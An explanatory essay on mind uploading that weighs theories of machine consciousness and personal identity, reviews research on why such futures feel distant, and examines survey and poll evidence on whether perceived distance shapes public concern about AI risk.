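The obstacle is the computer's wiring, not the silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious "in the same sense as we are" if its physical causal structure were close enough to a brain's. On this view, an emulation spread over 20,000 GPUs would have little or no experience, but a machine with a separate physical component for every neuron, connected as the neurons are, might have as much as a person.

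A supporter of IIT can thus accept much of Chalmers's story. The disagreement begins if engineers then let one chip take over the work of two, then four, until a single processor does everything. Chalmers describes a similar case, in which tiny people replace the neurons and gradually take on one another's jobs until only one person is left. He reasons that the experience would remain, but IIT implies that it would be lost even though behaviour never changed. It would have to either fade, as Joe's does, or disappear suddenly. Tononi and Koch could perhaps accept a sudden loss, because they already expect that if someone slowly weakened the fibres between the two halves of a brain, one mind would split into two at a definite moment. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Murray Shanahan, uses variations on gradual replacement to argue against IIT's verdict on computers.

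Kanai and Ma ask why the calculation should begin with transistors. A computer's dynamics might define larger units, each made from many pieces of hardware, and those units might be organised like a brain. IIT permits only one level of a system to be conscious, so the tiny complexes in the chips could still prevent the larger pattern from being conscious. Kanai and Ma don't claim this rule is false, but they see no need to assume it, and they say the conclusion about simulations depends on it.

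The rule is hard to test. The evidence for IIT comes from brains. Tononi and Koch report that a measure inspired by the theory falls when people lose consciousness, but other theories also predict that an unconscious brain is less integrated. IIT also implies, strangely, that a light sensor connected to one bit of memory has a tiny amount of experience. That doesn't refute the theory, but an untested rule is a poor basis for calling conscious emulations impossible.

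### Would the upload be you?

Whether you would survive is a separate question from whether the emulation is conscious, even if it remembers your childhood and asks for your family. The neuron-by-neuron thought experiment helps less with the question of survival than it first appears. Chalmers never replaces more than a tenth of the brain with one flip of his switch, and he concedes that if the switch replaced half, someone could reasonably say that it had created a new person. The scanning methods researchers are developing would cut the original brain into slices and then replace all of it at once.

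Suppose a gentler scanner leaves the original unharmed, so that you sit up on the table while the emulation wakes in the computer. Kanai and Ma would count two instances of the same conscious process, just as two very similar brains aren't one person. Both remember getting on the table, and both claim your name. They can't both be you, because then they would be the same person as each other, yet one could die tomorrow while the other went on for years. The obvious answer is that you are the one on the table and the emulation is a copy. A destructive scan would produce exactly the same emulation, and it would be odd if killing the person on the table turned that copy into you.

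People who hold a bodily account of identity think a person is a living human organism, or at least its brain. They conclude that a copy is someone else whether or not the original survives the scan, so a destructive scan kills the person and creates somebody with false memories. On a psychological account, a person survives if their memories, character and intentions continue. That could allow uploading, but two copies could both meet this condition. Defenders usually respond by requiring that there be only one successor, which makes a person's survival depend on whether anyone has started a second copy.

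*From Carbon to Silicon* (Taveira, 2025), a student thesis at Caltech, opens with a case that separates the two accounts. A car crash has left you with hours to live. Doctors can scan your brain and let a computer run a new, brainless body, or they can attempt a dangerous transplant of your brain into such a body. The transplant is your only chance if you are your brain, but the scan may be the safer choice if you are your psychology. Taveira argues that uploading can count as survival.

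In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that psychological continuity, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. Two future people could both be psychologically continuous with you, even though neither would strictly be you. By that standard, a destructive scan that produced one good emulation would be about as good as ordinary survival, and a scan that produced two would not be worse in the way death is. Parfit's view removes the puzzle about the technician, but many people are still afraid, particularly when they imagine themselves as the one still on the table.

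*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of the PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. In late 2020, 7,685 philosophers from around the world were invited to take it, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. On personal identity, 43.7% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 19.1% a biological view, and 14.9% the view that identity involves some further fact. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

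The survey also included a question about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. Of those who answered, 35.2% said that you would survive and 40.1% said that you would die. A larger share chose the psychological view than chose survival, so not all of that view's supporters can have thought that you would survive.

Another question was about uploading itself. PhilPeople's *Survey questions* gives its wording as "brain replaced by digital emulation", with a choice between survival and death. The answers are harder to interpret, since a philosopher might choose death because the emulation would feel nothing or because it would be somebody else. The wording also doesn't specify whether the replacement is gradual. The teletransporter question isolates the issue of survival, because the duplicate is flesh and blood and hardly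 anyone would doubt that it is conscious. According to *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), people who thought they would survive uploading tended to think they would survive the teletransporter too. The figures show that experts are divided about survival even when consciousness isn't in question, but Bourget and Chalmers don't offer any of them as a guide to the truth, because they aren't sure that philosophers' views converge on it.

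Susan Schneider, a philosopher who writes about AI, extends the worry to implants. In *Artificial You* (2019), she warns that people who plan to merge with AI step by step may end their own lives without realising it. If chips can't support consciousness, replacing enough of the brain with them would end it. Even if they can, the resulting person may be too different from the original to count as the same person. She suggests testing chips by replacing a small part of someone's brain and asking them whether any experience has gone missing. That could expose a chip that works badly, but if the chip copied its neurons perfectly, the person would give the same answer whether or not any experience was missing.

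Her warning would apply to a device that took over memory or decision-making while the brain tissue that used to perform those functions was removed or wasted away. It doesn't apply to Noland Arbaugh, whose implant records his neurons' activity without taking over any of their work.

### The argument about conscious AI

People disagree in the same way about whether chatbots and their successors could be conscious. *AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 book by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, records the range of views among prominent people. In 2023 Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%. The same year, a team that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio found that, according to many mainstream theories, there were "no obvious technological barriers" to building it. Seth points out that the team assumed for its review that the right computations are enough for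 consciousness. In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies much of modern AI, said that AI systems were already conscious. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) reports that Seth's essay arguing the other side won the 2025 Berggruen prize.

| View | An AI that copies no brain | An emulation on ordinary computers | An emulation on brain-like hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Conscious if it has the right organisation | Conscious if detailed enough | Conscious if detailed enough |
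| Integrated information theory | Next to no experience on ordinary computers | Next to no experience | Possibly as conscious as a person |
| Seth's biological naturalism | Unlikely | Unlikely | More plausible the more life-like it is |

If functionalists are right, engineers might create conscious experience in a computer without copying a brain, perhaps by accident, and long before anyone can scan a human brain. The specialists Caviola and Saad surveyed thought this route was more likely. If biological naturalists are right, simulated consciousness may never arise on ordinary computers, and calling it remote would be too optimistic.

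Doubts about whether chatbots are conscious don't automatically apply to emulations, which would reproduce a brain's inner workings as well as its output. A functionalist can consistently think that today's chatbots feel nothing and that an emulated brain would feel everything a biological one does, but a supporter of integrated information theory (IIT) can't make that distinction between programs running on the same ordinary hardware.

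None of these theories predicts when a human brain will run on a computer. Some of the biology behind Seth's argument could affect the date, because an emulation that has to model metabolism will need more measurements and more computing power. But whether the finished emulation has experiences, or is the person it copies, makes no difference to the work of building it. The median neuroscientist in the 2024 survey gave even odds of a human emulation by 2125. Suppose a reader accepts that figure, then gives even odds that the emulation would be conscious, and even odds again that a conscious one would be the original person:

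50% × 50% × 50% = 12.5%

A convinced biological naturalist would put the second number near zero, which would make the result near zero too. The chance of a working emulation by 2125 would still be 50%, and the emulation would presumably insist that it was conscious, since it would behave just like the person it copied.

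## Why do these futures feel so far away?

Scanning one human brain within ten years would take about 24,000 electron microscopes, and Henry Markram promised a simulated human brain by 2019 but didn't deliver one. Both are fair reasons to expect a long wait for brain emulation. But most people who find mind uploading remote have presumably never heard of either, so something else must make it feel remote to them. Psychologists have an influential theory of what makes things feel distant, but it has done badly in recent tests.

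### Telling a reason from a feeling

A good reason for calling a technology distant depends on facts about the technology, so it should weaken when those facts change. The feeling that a technology is distant may persist even when the facts change, but it may shift when someone describes the technology differently.

Researchers could test this by asking one group of people when scientists will emulate a human brain, and another group when a computer will run a working model of a dead volunteer's brain, built neuron by neuron from microscope images. The two questions describe much the same event, so if the groups give very different dates, the wording partly explains their answers.

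Something similar seems to happen with forecasts of AI. According to AI Impacts, a project that studies such forecasts, the economist Robin Hanson distrusts AI researchers who say "50 years", partly because they give different timescales when asked when most people will lose their jobs. Some of that difference could be reasonable, since a machine might be able to do a job long before an employer uses it.

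The test can show that wording matters, but not which wording gives the better answer. A detailed description can make an event feel closer without adding any evidence that it is closer. Eon Systems' video of a virtual fly walking up to a banana probably made uploading feel closer to many viewers, although the brain model controlled very little of what they saw.

### Why distance and vagueness might go together

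Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance*, start from the idea that everyone measures distance from themselves, here and now. Something can be far away in four ways:

- in time, such as next year compared with tomorrow
- in space
- socially, when it concerns someone unlike oneself
- in likelihood, when it may never happen

According to construal level theory, the further away something is, the more abstractly people picture it. When a friend's wedding is a year away, people think of love and well-dressed guests. The day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

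Mind uploading is distant in all four ways. It has no date or place, it would happen to somebody else, and it may never happen. The theory predicts that people will think of it as "living forever" and give little thought to practical details such as who would pay for the electricity. Noland Arbaugh, by contrast, is a specific person who had surgery on a known day to receive his implant.

Trope and Liberman also claim that the four distances are related in people's minds. If so, the less likely an event seems, the further in the future it should seem. This might help explain why people slip so easily from saying that uploading will take a long time to saying that it will never happen.

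According to the theory, the reverse is also true, and thinking about something abstractly makes it feel further away. *The effect of level of construal on the temporal distance of activity* (Liberman, Trope and colleagues, 2007) reports four studies of this. People who thought about why someone would do something expected it to happen later than people who thought about how. People also expected an action to happen later if they thought about what it implied about someone's personality rather than the objects that person would use.

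Together, the two claims would form a loop. People picture an undated future vaguely, and the vagueness makes it feel even further away, even if the state of the research hasn't changed. This could explain why people dismiss uploading, but only if the experiments behind the two claims are sound.

### From 32 participants to 11,775

In one of the best-known experiments, from 1998, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope gave 32 people a list of 19 everyday activities, such as locking a door. For each activity, participants chose between a concrete description ("putting a key in the lock") and an abstract one ("securing the house"). Those who imagined doing the activities next year chose the abstract description more often than those who imagined doing them tomorrow.

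The difference was large, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.92. *d* is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. At 0.92, a random member of the "next year" group would outscore a random member of the "tomorrow" group about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 2,941 people. About 8,800 more took part in similar experiments on the other three kinds of distance. In all, 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions collected usable data. The researchers registered their analysis before collecting any data, so they couldn't choose a favourable one afterwards.

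| Kind of distance | What participants imagined | Original *d* | New *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Acting tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | Living in a new home nearby or in a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | A person much like them or very unlike them | – | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who had a 95% or a 5% chance of moving | – | 0.03 |

The last two experiments were new designs, so they have no single original to compare with. For time, people who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for tomorrow:

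(9.41 − 9.09) ÷ 4.0 ≈ 0.08

With an effect this small, the random member of the "next year" group would come out ahead only about 52% of the time.

The social result was the opposite of what was predicted, probably because the abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer and participants chose nicer descriptions for people like themselves. After Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect disappeared (*d* = 0.006).

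Earlier experiments were too small to measure effects like these. A study needs nearly 5,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08, and the median earlier experiment had 70. An experiment that small can reach statistical significance only if it happens to find a large effect. If journals then publish mainly the significant results, a literature can contain hundreds of supportive experiments and still be badly wrong. A 2015 review of the published studies found a medium-sized effect, but when other researchers corrected its data for this bias, their estimate was close to zero.

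Other replications have had similar results. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) twice failed to find that people picture unlikely events more abstractly. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference talk, reports that 19 of 20 randomly chosen published studies failed to replicate with 2.5 times as many participants as the originals.

The theory's defenders blame the way Calderon and colleagues carried out the project. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a published commentary, criticizes the project for inattentive participants, poor translations, confusing instructions, and people answering in a language that wasn't their own. It also describes a reanalysis and a new study that both found an effect of time.

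Some of these complaints are fair. In the time experiment, 21.5% of participants later failed a question about what they had been asked to imagine. But excluding them didn't make the effect larger, and Calderon and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied by language. The defenders may still be right that time has some effect. Where the two descriptions sounded equally pleasant, the estimate for time rose from 0.08 to 0.12, still a small fraction of 0.92.

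Another objection is that choosing between two descriptions captures only part of what the theory means by abstraction. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary, also raises concerns about measurement, and favors revising the theory over declaring it a success or a failure. The test is sensitive, though, since scores changed a great deal (*d* = 1.42) when researchers simply told people to think abstractly.

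The experiments also differ greatly from the case of uploading. Painting a room next year is a familiar activity with a short delay, while an emulated human brain may be a century away. The multi-laboratory project tested only whether distance makes people think abstractly. The idea that uploading feels remote because it is abstract depends on the reverse claim, that abstractness makes things feel distant, which the project did not test. That claim could be true even if the first one is weak, but it needs its own large test before it can explain much.

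### Near and far thinking

Hanson, who wrote a book about an economy of emulated people, built a broader account on Trope and Liberman's work. In "near" mode, people think about particular things around them, including the practical details that get in the way. In "far" mode, they think in simple outlines about strangers and large symbolic questions, and make confident predictions and extreme judgements. *Near-Far Summary*, a post on his blog, adds that people are more idealistic in far mode.

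This fits the way people argue about uploading. Enthusiasts promise an end to death and critics call uploading an impossible dream, but few on either side mention how long it takes to proofread a neuron. Because the account fits both camps, though, it can't explain why a person joins one and not the other. It also relies partly on the link between distance and abstraction that Calderon and colleagues found to be so weak.

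Hanson's claim that people are overconfident about abstract, distant things can be tested separately by comparing old forecasts with what happened. The claim counts against confident dismissals as much as confident promises, because someone who gives uploading no chance before 2200 is also making a very confident forecast about something distant.

### When a claim sounds absurd

Mind uploading involves a thinking machine and a dead person who comes back to life. Thinking machines were fiction until recently, and nobody has seen a dead person come back, so it is natural to reject the idea at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, used the term "absurdity heuristic" for this habit of judging a claim false because it sounds absurd. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, a blog post that partly defends the habit, quotes his 2007 account of three situations in which it goes wrong.

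In the first case, people know the underlying laws and can calculate the answer. Most objects fall when released, but anyone who can work out the forces on a helium balloon should expect it to rise, however odd that seems. In the second, people have good but less direct evidence, such as a body of studies, and ignore it because the conclusion offends common sense. In the third, the world changes so much that the past is a poor guide to what will seem normal. Yudkowsky thinks this usually happens over 50 years or so.

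His historical example is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest. In 1913, de Forest's accusers called "absurd" his claim that he would send a human voice across the Atlantic before many years had passed, and treated it as evidence that he had defrauded investors in his company. Two years later, AT&T engineers sent speech from Virginia to Paris.

De Forest's story is appealing because he was right about radio, but people also invested in perpetual-motion machines, which don't work. A fair test would need a list of all the claims that once sounded absurd, including the forgotten ones. Yudkowsky nevertheless says that over the last few centuries people would have done better to say "I don't know" than to judge claims by how absurd they sounded.

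How often would the absurd claims have to come true for that to be right? Suppose someone gives ten such claims a 1% chance each, and one of them comes true. A standard way to score forecasts is to take the logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened, and add up the results. Scores closer to zero are better:

1% for each claim: 9 × ln(0.99) + ln(0.01) ≈ −4.7

50% for each claim ("I don't know"): 10 × ln(0.5) ≈ −6.9

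10% for each claim: 9 × ln(0.9) + ln(0.1) ≈ −3.3

If one in ten absurd claims comes true, a sceptic who gives each a 1% chance still scores better than someone who says "I don't know". By this measure, "I don't know" wins only if more than about 15% of the claims come true. Nobody has a complete list of them, so Yudkowsky's claim about the last few centuries is hard to accept as it stands. But the sceptic would have scored even better by giving each claim a 10% chance. Strangeness is a fair reason to call something unlikely, but not to put its chances near zero.

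*Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* gives a deeper defence of rejecting ideas because they sound silly, which it argues every argument eventually does. Its example is Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and about as long as Ireland. A critic might calculate that it would cost ten times its budget, but this assumes that Saudi builders can't work ten times more cheaply than everyone else. The critic could check that too, but would then have to assume that nobody is hiding an amazing new building method.

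That seems right, and it also applies to arguments about emulation. The estimate of 24,000 microscopes assumes that no laboratory has secretly built a scanner a thousand times faster. The important thing is how much a person checks before giving up on a claim. The post suggests recording how often one's own predictions come true. If events that someone gives a 1% chance happen a third of the time, that person is dismissing ideas too early.

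The post also suggests asking why someone is making the claim. Kurzweil wants to escape death and start-ups need investors, which could explain their early dates for uploading even if those dates are wrong. The neuroscientists who gave even odds of a human emulation by 2125 are harder to dismiss this way, because most of them had nothing to sell. The post's author recommends this kind of reasoning but dislikes it, because a person with a suspicious motive can still be right.

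A gut reaction to one part of an idea can also affect how people judge the rest. In Scientific American, Hillary Rosner wrote that "on a gut level" it seemed implausible that she would remain herself after an upload. Her doubt was about identity, not about when the technology could be built. She had also talked to the bioethicist James Hughes about gene therapy that would let people shoot lasers out of their eyes. When she asked whether he really expected this, he said transhumanists "try not to freak out newbies too much". A reader who encounters uploading alongside laser eyes may well put them in the same category, even though there is a published estimate of how many microscopes uploading would require.

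### What people think of brain chips and uploads

People's feelings about the technologies might also make them seem remote. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) reports a November 2021 survey of 10,260 US adults that included questions about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Only 13% thought widespread use would be a good idea for society, 56% thought it a bad idea, and the rest weren't sure. Most (78%) said they wouldn't want a chip themselves.

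Medical uses were much more popular, with 77% favouring brain chips that would help paralysed people move and 64% favouring them for treating mental decline in old age. Most people therefore object to healthy people using the chip to become cleverer, not to the chip itself. Neuralink and Merge Labs hope to reach that use eventually. The survey came more than two years before Arbaugh's operation, so respondents were judging a description and had no well-known user in mind.

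Fewer researchers have studied attitudes to uploading. *What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of studies with roughly a thousand participants in all. Participants read a short story about a scientist who transfers his consciousness out of his brain, then rated how strongly they approved of or condemned what he had done. The researchers also measured the participants' attitudes and personalities.

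They varied the story to see which details mattered. In some versions the mind went to a computer, and in others to an android, an artificial brain or even a chimpanzee. Neither the destination nor whether the scientist's body stopped working explained the results. The readers' characteristics were more informative. People who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who cared more about moral purity, were more likely to condemn the upload. People who knew and liked science fiction were more likely to approve, as were people who feared death.

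People who value purity disapprove of uploading, perhaps because they see the body as something people shouldn't tamper with. People who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading, which suggests that they saw it as a way to avoid dying. Reading science fiction may make uploading seem less strange, or people who already like strange ideas may choose to read it. Researchers can't settle this with an experiment, because they can't randomly assign people to love science fiction.

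### Does disapproval make a technology seem less likely?

Laakasuo and colleagues asked whether uploading was right, not whether it would happen, and in their story the transfer had already worked. There seems to be no published experiment on whether disgust at uploading or brain implants leads people to think they will never happen, though that is easy to imagine.

An older Pew survey suggests that many don't. In 2016, about two-thirds of US adults said they wouldn't want a brain chip to improve their mental abilities, yet just over half expected implanted computer chips to be routine by 2066. The comparison is loose, because an implanted chip could be as simple as the one in Zi Teng Wang's hand. Still, some people must have expected implanted chips to become common without wanting one in their brain.

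A proper experiment could use the split that Pew found in 2021. Researchers would describe the same brain implant to everyone, but tell half of the participants that it was for paralysed patients and the other half that it was for ambitious office workers. They would then ask when engineers would get it to work, rather than when people would be using it, because regulators have good reasons to approve a medical device sooner. If the second group gave later dates, disapproval would be a plausible cause.

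People who object to these futures on moral grounds sometimes call them impractical too. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscience researcher at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that putting energy into digital immortality instead of protecting ecosystems seems "both impractical and selfish". But she accepts that a detailed enough simulation of a human brain could in theory be conscious, so her moral objection hasn't led her to call digital immortality impossible.

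### Boston and Silicon Valley

Davy Deng, who works on emulating the worm, says that when he mentions whole brain emulation in Silicon Valley, "people lean forward", but in Boston he tends to get "some suspicious looks". He thinks both the hype and the scepticism have obscured the real progress.

This is one person's impression, and leaning forward can show interest without a belief that the technology is close. But the impression matches some of the predicted dates. Eon Systems, in San Francisco, hopes to emulate a mouse years before researchers cited by the McGovern Institute, near Boston, expect even a map of its brain.

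Being wrong has different consequences in the two places. An investor who backs ten companies can lose money on nine and still do well if the tenth succeeds, so investors have reason to listen to unlikely ideas. An academic who promises to emulate a brain and fails may damage a whole field's reputation. The Boston researchers also work every day with tissue that tears and neurons that are hard to keep in focus. So an investor can consider emulation worth a bet while a neuroscientist considers it a distraction, even if both think it equally likely to arrive by 2060.

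Colleagues at the same institute disagree too. Ila Fiete, who also works at the McGovern Institute, thinks that transferring consciousness to a machine could be possible. Alan Jasanoff says that, given what scientists now know, "it is hard to imagine how this could be done", though he adds "never say never". A neuroscientist's failure to imagine a method is better evidence than a stranger's sense that the idea is silly, because the neuroscientist has considered more of the possible methods. But it is evidence only about methods that people can think of today, and in 1979 Francis Crick couldn't think of a way to map a cubic millimetre of brain.

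## Does a sense of distance change how the public judges long-run AI risk?

In an interview in early 2015, Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher and co-founder of the online course company Coursera, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", according to Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. People might live on Mars one day, and overcrowding there might become a terrible problem, but he saw no useful work to do on it yet.

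If the public thinks the same way, a sense of distance might be weakening concern about long-run AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes lasting, civilisation-wide harm. This could happen in two steps: people would worry less about a danger they think is far off, and doubts about cyborgs and uploaded minds would spread to AI risk because people hear about these topics together. Either step could happen without the other.

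### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng's comparison depended on a date. In the longer quotation in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he said that the problem might be hundreds or even thousands of years away. He later repeated the comparison in writing. "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" wrote Ng, in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*

In March 2017 he told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that he saw "no clear path to how AI can become sentient", and again spoke of hundreds or thousands of years. By then he was also complaining that hype about evil AI was hiding a much more serious problem, the loss of jobs. That objection doesn't depend on how far off dangerous AI is, so even someone who expected it next year could make it.

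Ng's remarks combine a late date with a lack of concern, but he is an expert who had thought about the technology. Surveys and experiments can test whether other people's worries depend on dates in the same way.

### Most people don't expect a long wait

If distance explains why people aren't more worried about AI, many of them should expect advanced AI to arrive late. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, asks Americans about timing and concern in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports on a survey of 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. Respondents guessed how many years it would take to create the first AGI, the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence, and said how far they agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction".

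*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that respondents' median guess in 2023 was two years until AGI and five until superintelligence, and that 47.9% agreed with the statement about extinction. Their guess for AGI implies 2025, a quarter of a century before the date that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave in 2026.

These figures probably make people look more certain than they were. The medians leave out respondents who thought the technology would never exist, and the agreement figures in this survey leave out people without an opinion. The researchers also chose not to define AGI or superintelligence, and ChatGPT was only a few months old, so some respondents may have pictured a slightly better chatbot. Even so, the median guess was two years, so people can hardly be ignoring AGI because it seems centuries away.

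The public was already making short guesses before ChatGPT. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes an earlier survey in which Americans expected very capable AI sooner than AI researchers did. The two groups had answered questions with different definitions of such AI, but the team doubted that this explained the gap. Its July 2017 pilot survey had given the public a definition from a study of researchers, and the results were similar.

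A study of distance that leaves out people who answer "never" may miss those who are least worried. A Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), separated "never" from "late" by asking two questions. Its 1,026 respondents first said whether AI would lead to each of six outcomes, including "superintelligent machines beyond human control", and only those who said yes then gave a date. But only about a quarter of the people invited took part, and they may have been more interested in AI than those who didn't.

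National averages also can't show whether the people who expect AGI soonest worry most. Researchers have to compare each person's expected date with that person's level of concern. Pauketat and colleagues found that people who saw a greater risk of extinction also tended to see AI as threatening and to want bans on some kinds of it. They don't discuss whether those people gave earlier dates, but they have published their data, so anyone could check. A later analysis of the same survey, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), used trust and perceived risk to predict support for slowing or banning AI, but did not include expected dates as a predictor.

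Even a strong correlation between worrying about AI and expecting it to advance sooner would be hard to interpret, because worried people may read more about AI and pick up earlier dates from what they read. Attitudes may also shape forecasts directly. In *World Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat and Ladak studied what kind of future people expected if AI became sentient. All of the forecasts varied with people's politics, how much of a mind they saw in AI, and how readily they attributed human traits to things.

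### What happens when researchers change the date

An experiment can avoid this problem by giving similar people different dates. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran one with 2,440 US adults in March 2024. As UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) explains, three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many jobs, from software engineers to nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A fourth group read no forecast. Participants then estimated when AI would take over their own job and other people's, rated how worried they were about losing work, and gave their views on several policies.

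The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines, the closest being 2026, generally didn't increase concern about job losses or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three forecasts made people more concerned than no forecast did, but had no effect on the policies they wanted.

The furthest date, 2060, was the only one that significantly raised worry on its own. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more believable. For example, a reader who thinks a forecast for 2060 has a 40% chance of being right has much more reason to expect the event than one who gives a forecast for 2026 a 5% chance, despite the longer wait. If a campaigner brings the date forward, the loss of credibility may therefore cancel out the added urgency.

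Participants in the study hardly changed their own estimates of when the job losses would come, so most of them presumably didn't accept the date they had read. The experiment is therefore good evidence that announcing an early date does little, but weaker evidence about how people would feel if they came to believe the losses would come early.

It could also have missed a small effect. With four equal groups of 610 people, the smallest difference between two groups that the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting is

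d ≈ 2.8 × √(2 ÷ 610) ≈ 0.16

where *d* is the effect size. The link between time and abstract thinking in the large replication of construal level theory was only half that size, at 0.08. If dates affect worry about as weakly, Menon and Zhang would probably have seen nothing.

The outcome studied was unemployment, which many people have experienced or seen a relative go through. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so people have less to judge it by, and a date might matter more. It might also matter less if people find the idea unbelievable.

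### The climate comparison

Climate campaigners have had a similar debate. Psychologists once argued that people did too little about climate change because it seemed to threaten future generations in faraway places, so campaigners were advised to talk about floods and heatwaves close to home. Some early surveys supported this, since people who saw climate change as closer were also more concerned about it.

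Later research gave less support to the idea that distance keeps people from acting on climate change. Polls in many countries found that most people thought climate change was already happening, so distance couldn't be the main obstacle. Experiments that made the danger seem closer had mixed results. The early correlations may partly reflect the reverse effect, because people who already worry about the climate are more likely to connect a local flood with it. According to Menon and Zhang's abstract, the wider literature finds that making people feel closer to a risk doesn't necessarily increase their support for policies against it.

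The AI surveys look much the same, with most people expecting advanced AI soon. But unlike climate change, which has more than a century of temperature records, AI has no record of past catastrophes for a doubter to check. Someone who isn't worried about extinction from AI may therefore doubt that it will happen at all, and an earlier predicted date wouldn't address that doubt.

### Did 2026 bring the danger closer?

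In September 2026, several current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Within weeks, pollsters published several surveys on whether the public agreed. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports one by Public First for Politico, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports one by Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post. Quinnipiac University Poll published a third, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

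| Poll | When | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, in The Blaze | 13–15 September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| | | There is a significant risk | 20% |
| | | There is a moderate risk | 26% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | published 30 September | They are concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | published in October | There is a high risk of human extinction | 33% |

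The polls agree more closely than they seem to. In the Public First poll, 37% chose one of the top two answers, close to the 33% who told Ipsos that the risk was high. Including those who saw a moderate risk brings the Ipsos total to 63%, nearer to Quinnipiac's 73%. But comparing Ipsos's 33% with Quinnipiac's 73% as "before" and "after" figures would make it look as if concern had more than doubled.

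The same caution applies to a study described in March by Hedrih (2026) in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. Its participants mostly held optimistic views of AI and tended to disagree with extremely negative ones. These results contrast strikingly with September's, but the study was conducted online and asked different questions, so it can't serve as a baseline for measuring change.

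A better measure comes from asking the same question again. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Pauketat and colleagues reused the question a few months later and found slightly more concern. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares results from 2023 with new ones from 2026:

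| Group | Concerned in 2023 | Concerned in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

If liberals make up 30% of the public, their 19-point rise would by itself add nearly six points to the national figure. So concern has probably grown, unless people in the political middle moved the other way. But with only two readings three years apart, we can't tell how much of the rise came in 2026 or whether any single event caused it.

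Liberals and conservatives lived through the same three years of AI progress and warnings, so the split between them is evidence against the idea that events made AI feel closer to everyone. Politics is a more likely explanation, since President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Conservatives may also have followed different news, which would have given them less reason to change their minds.

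The apparent size of the political gap depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. But in the Public First poll, 17% of people on both the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from the same month, concludes that views on AI don't closely follow party.

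These figures all measure concern, not when people expect powerful AI. Liberals may worry more because they now expect it sooner, think it more dangerous, or trust the government less to control it. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people several times how concerned they are and when they expect powerful AI, then see whether concern rises most among those whose expected wait shortens most.

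The CBS survey suggests one reason worry doesn't lead people to demand a halt. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But very few wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China and many hoped for medical discoveries. Respondents preferred to slow it down. People can reason this way even if they believe the danger is only a few years off.

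### The deaths people can picture

An AI catastrophe could happen soon and still have consequences that feel remote. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. His reason was that only the second war would prevent all the generations that might have followed.

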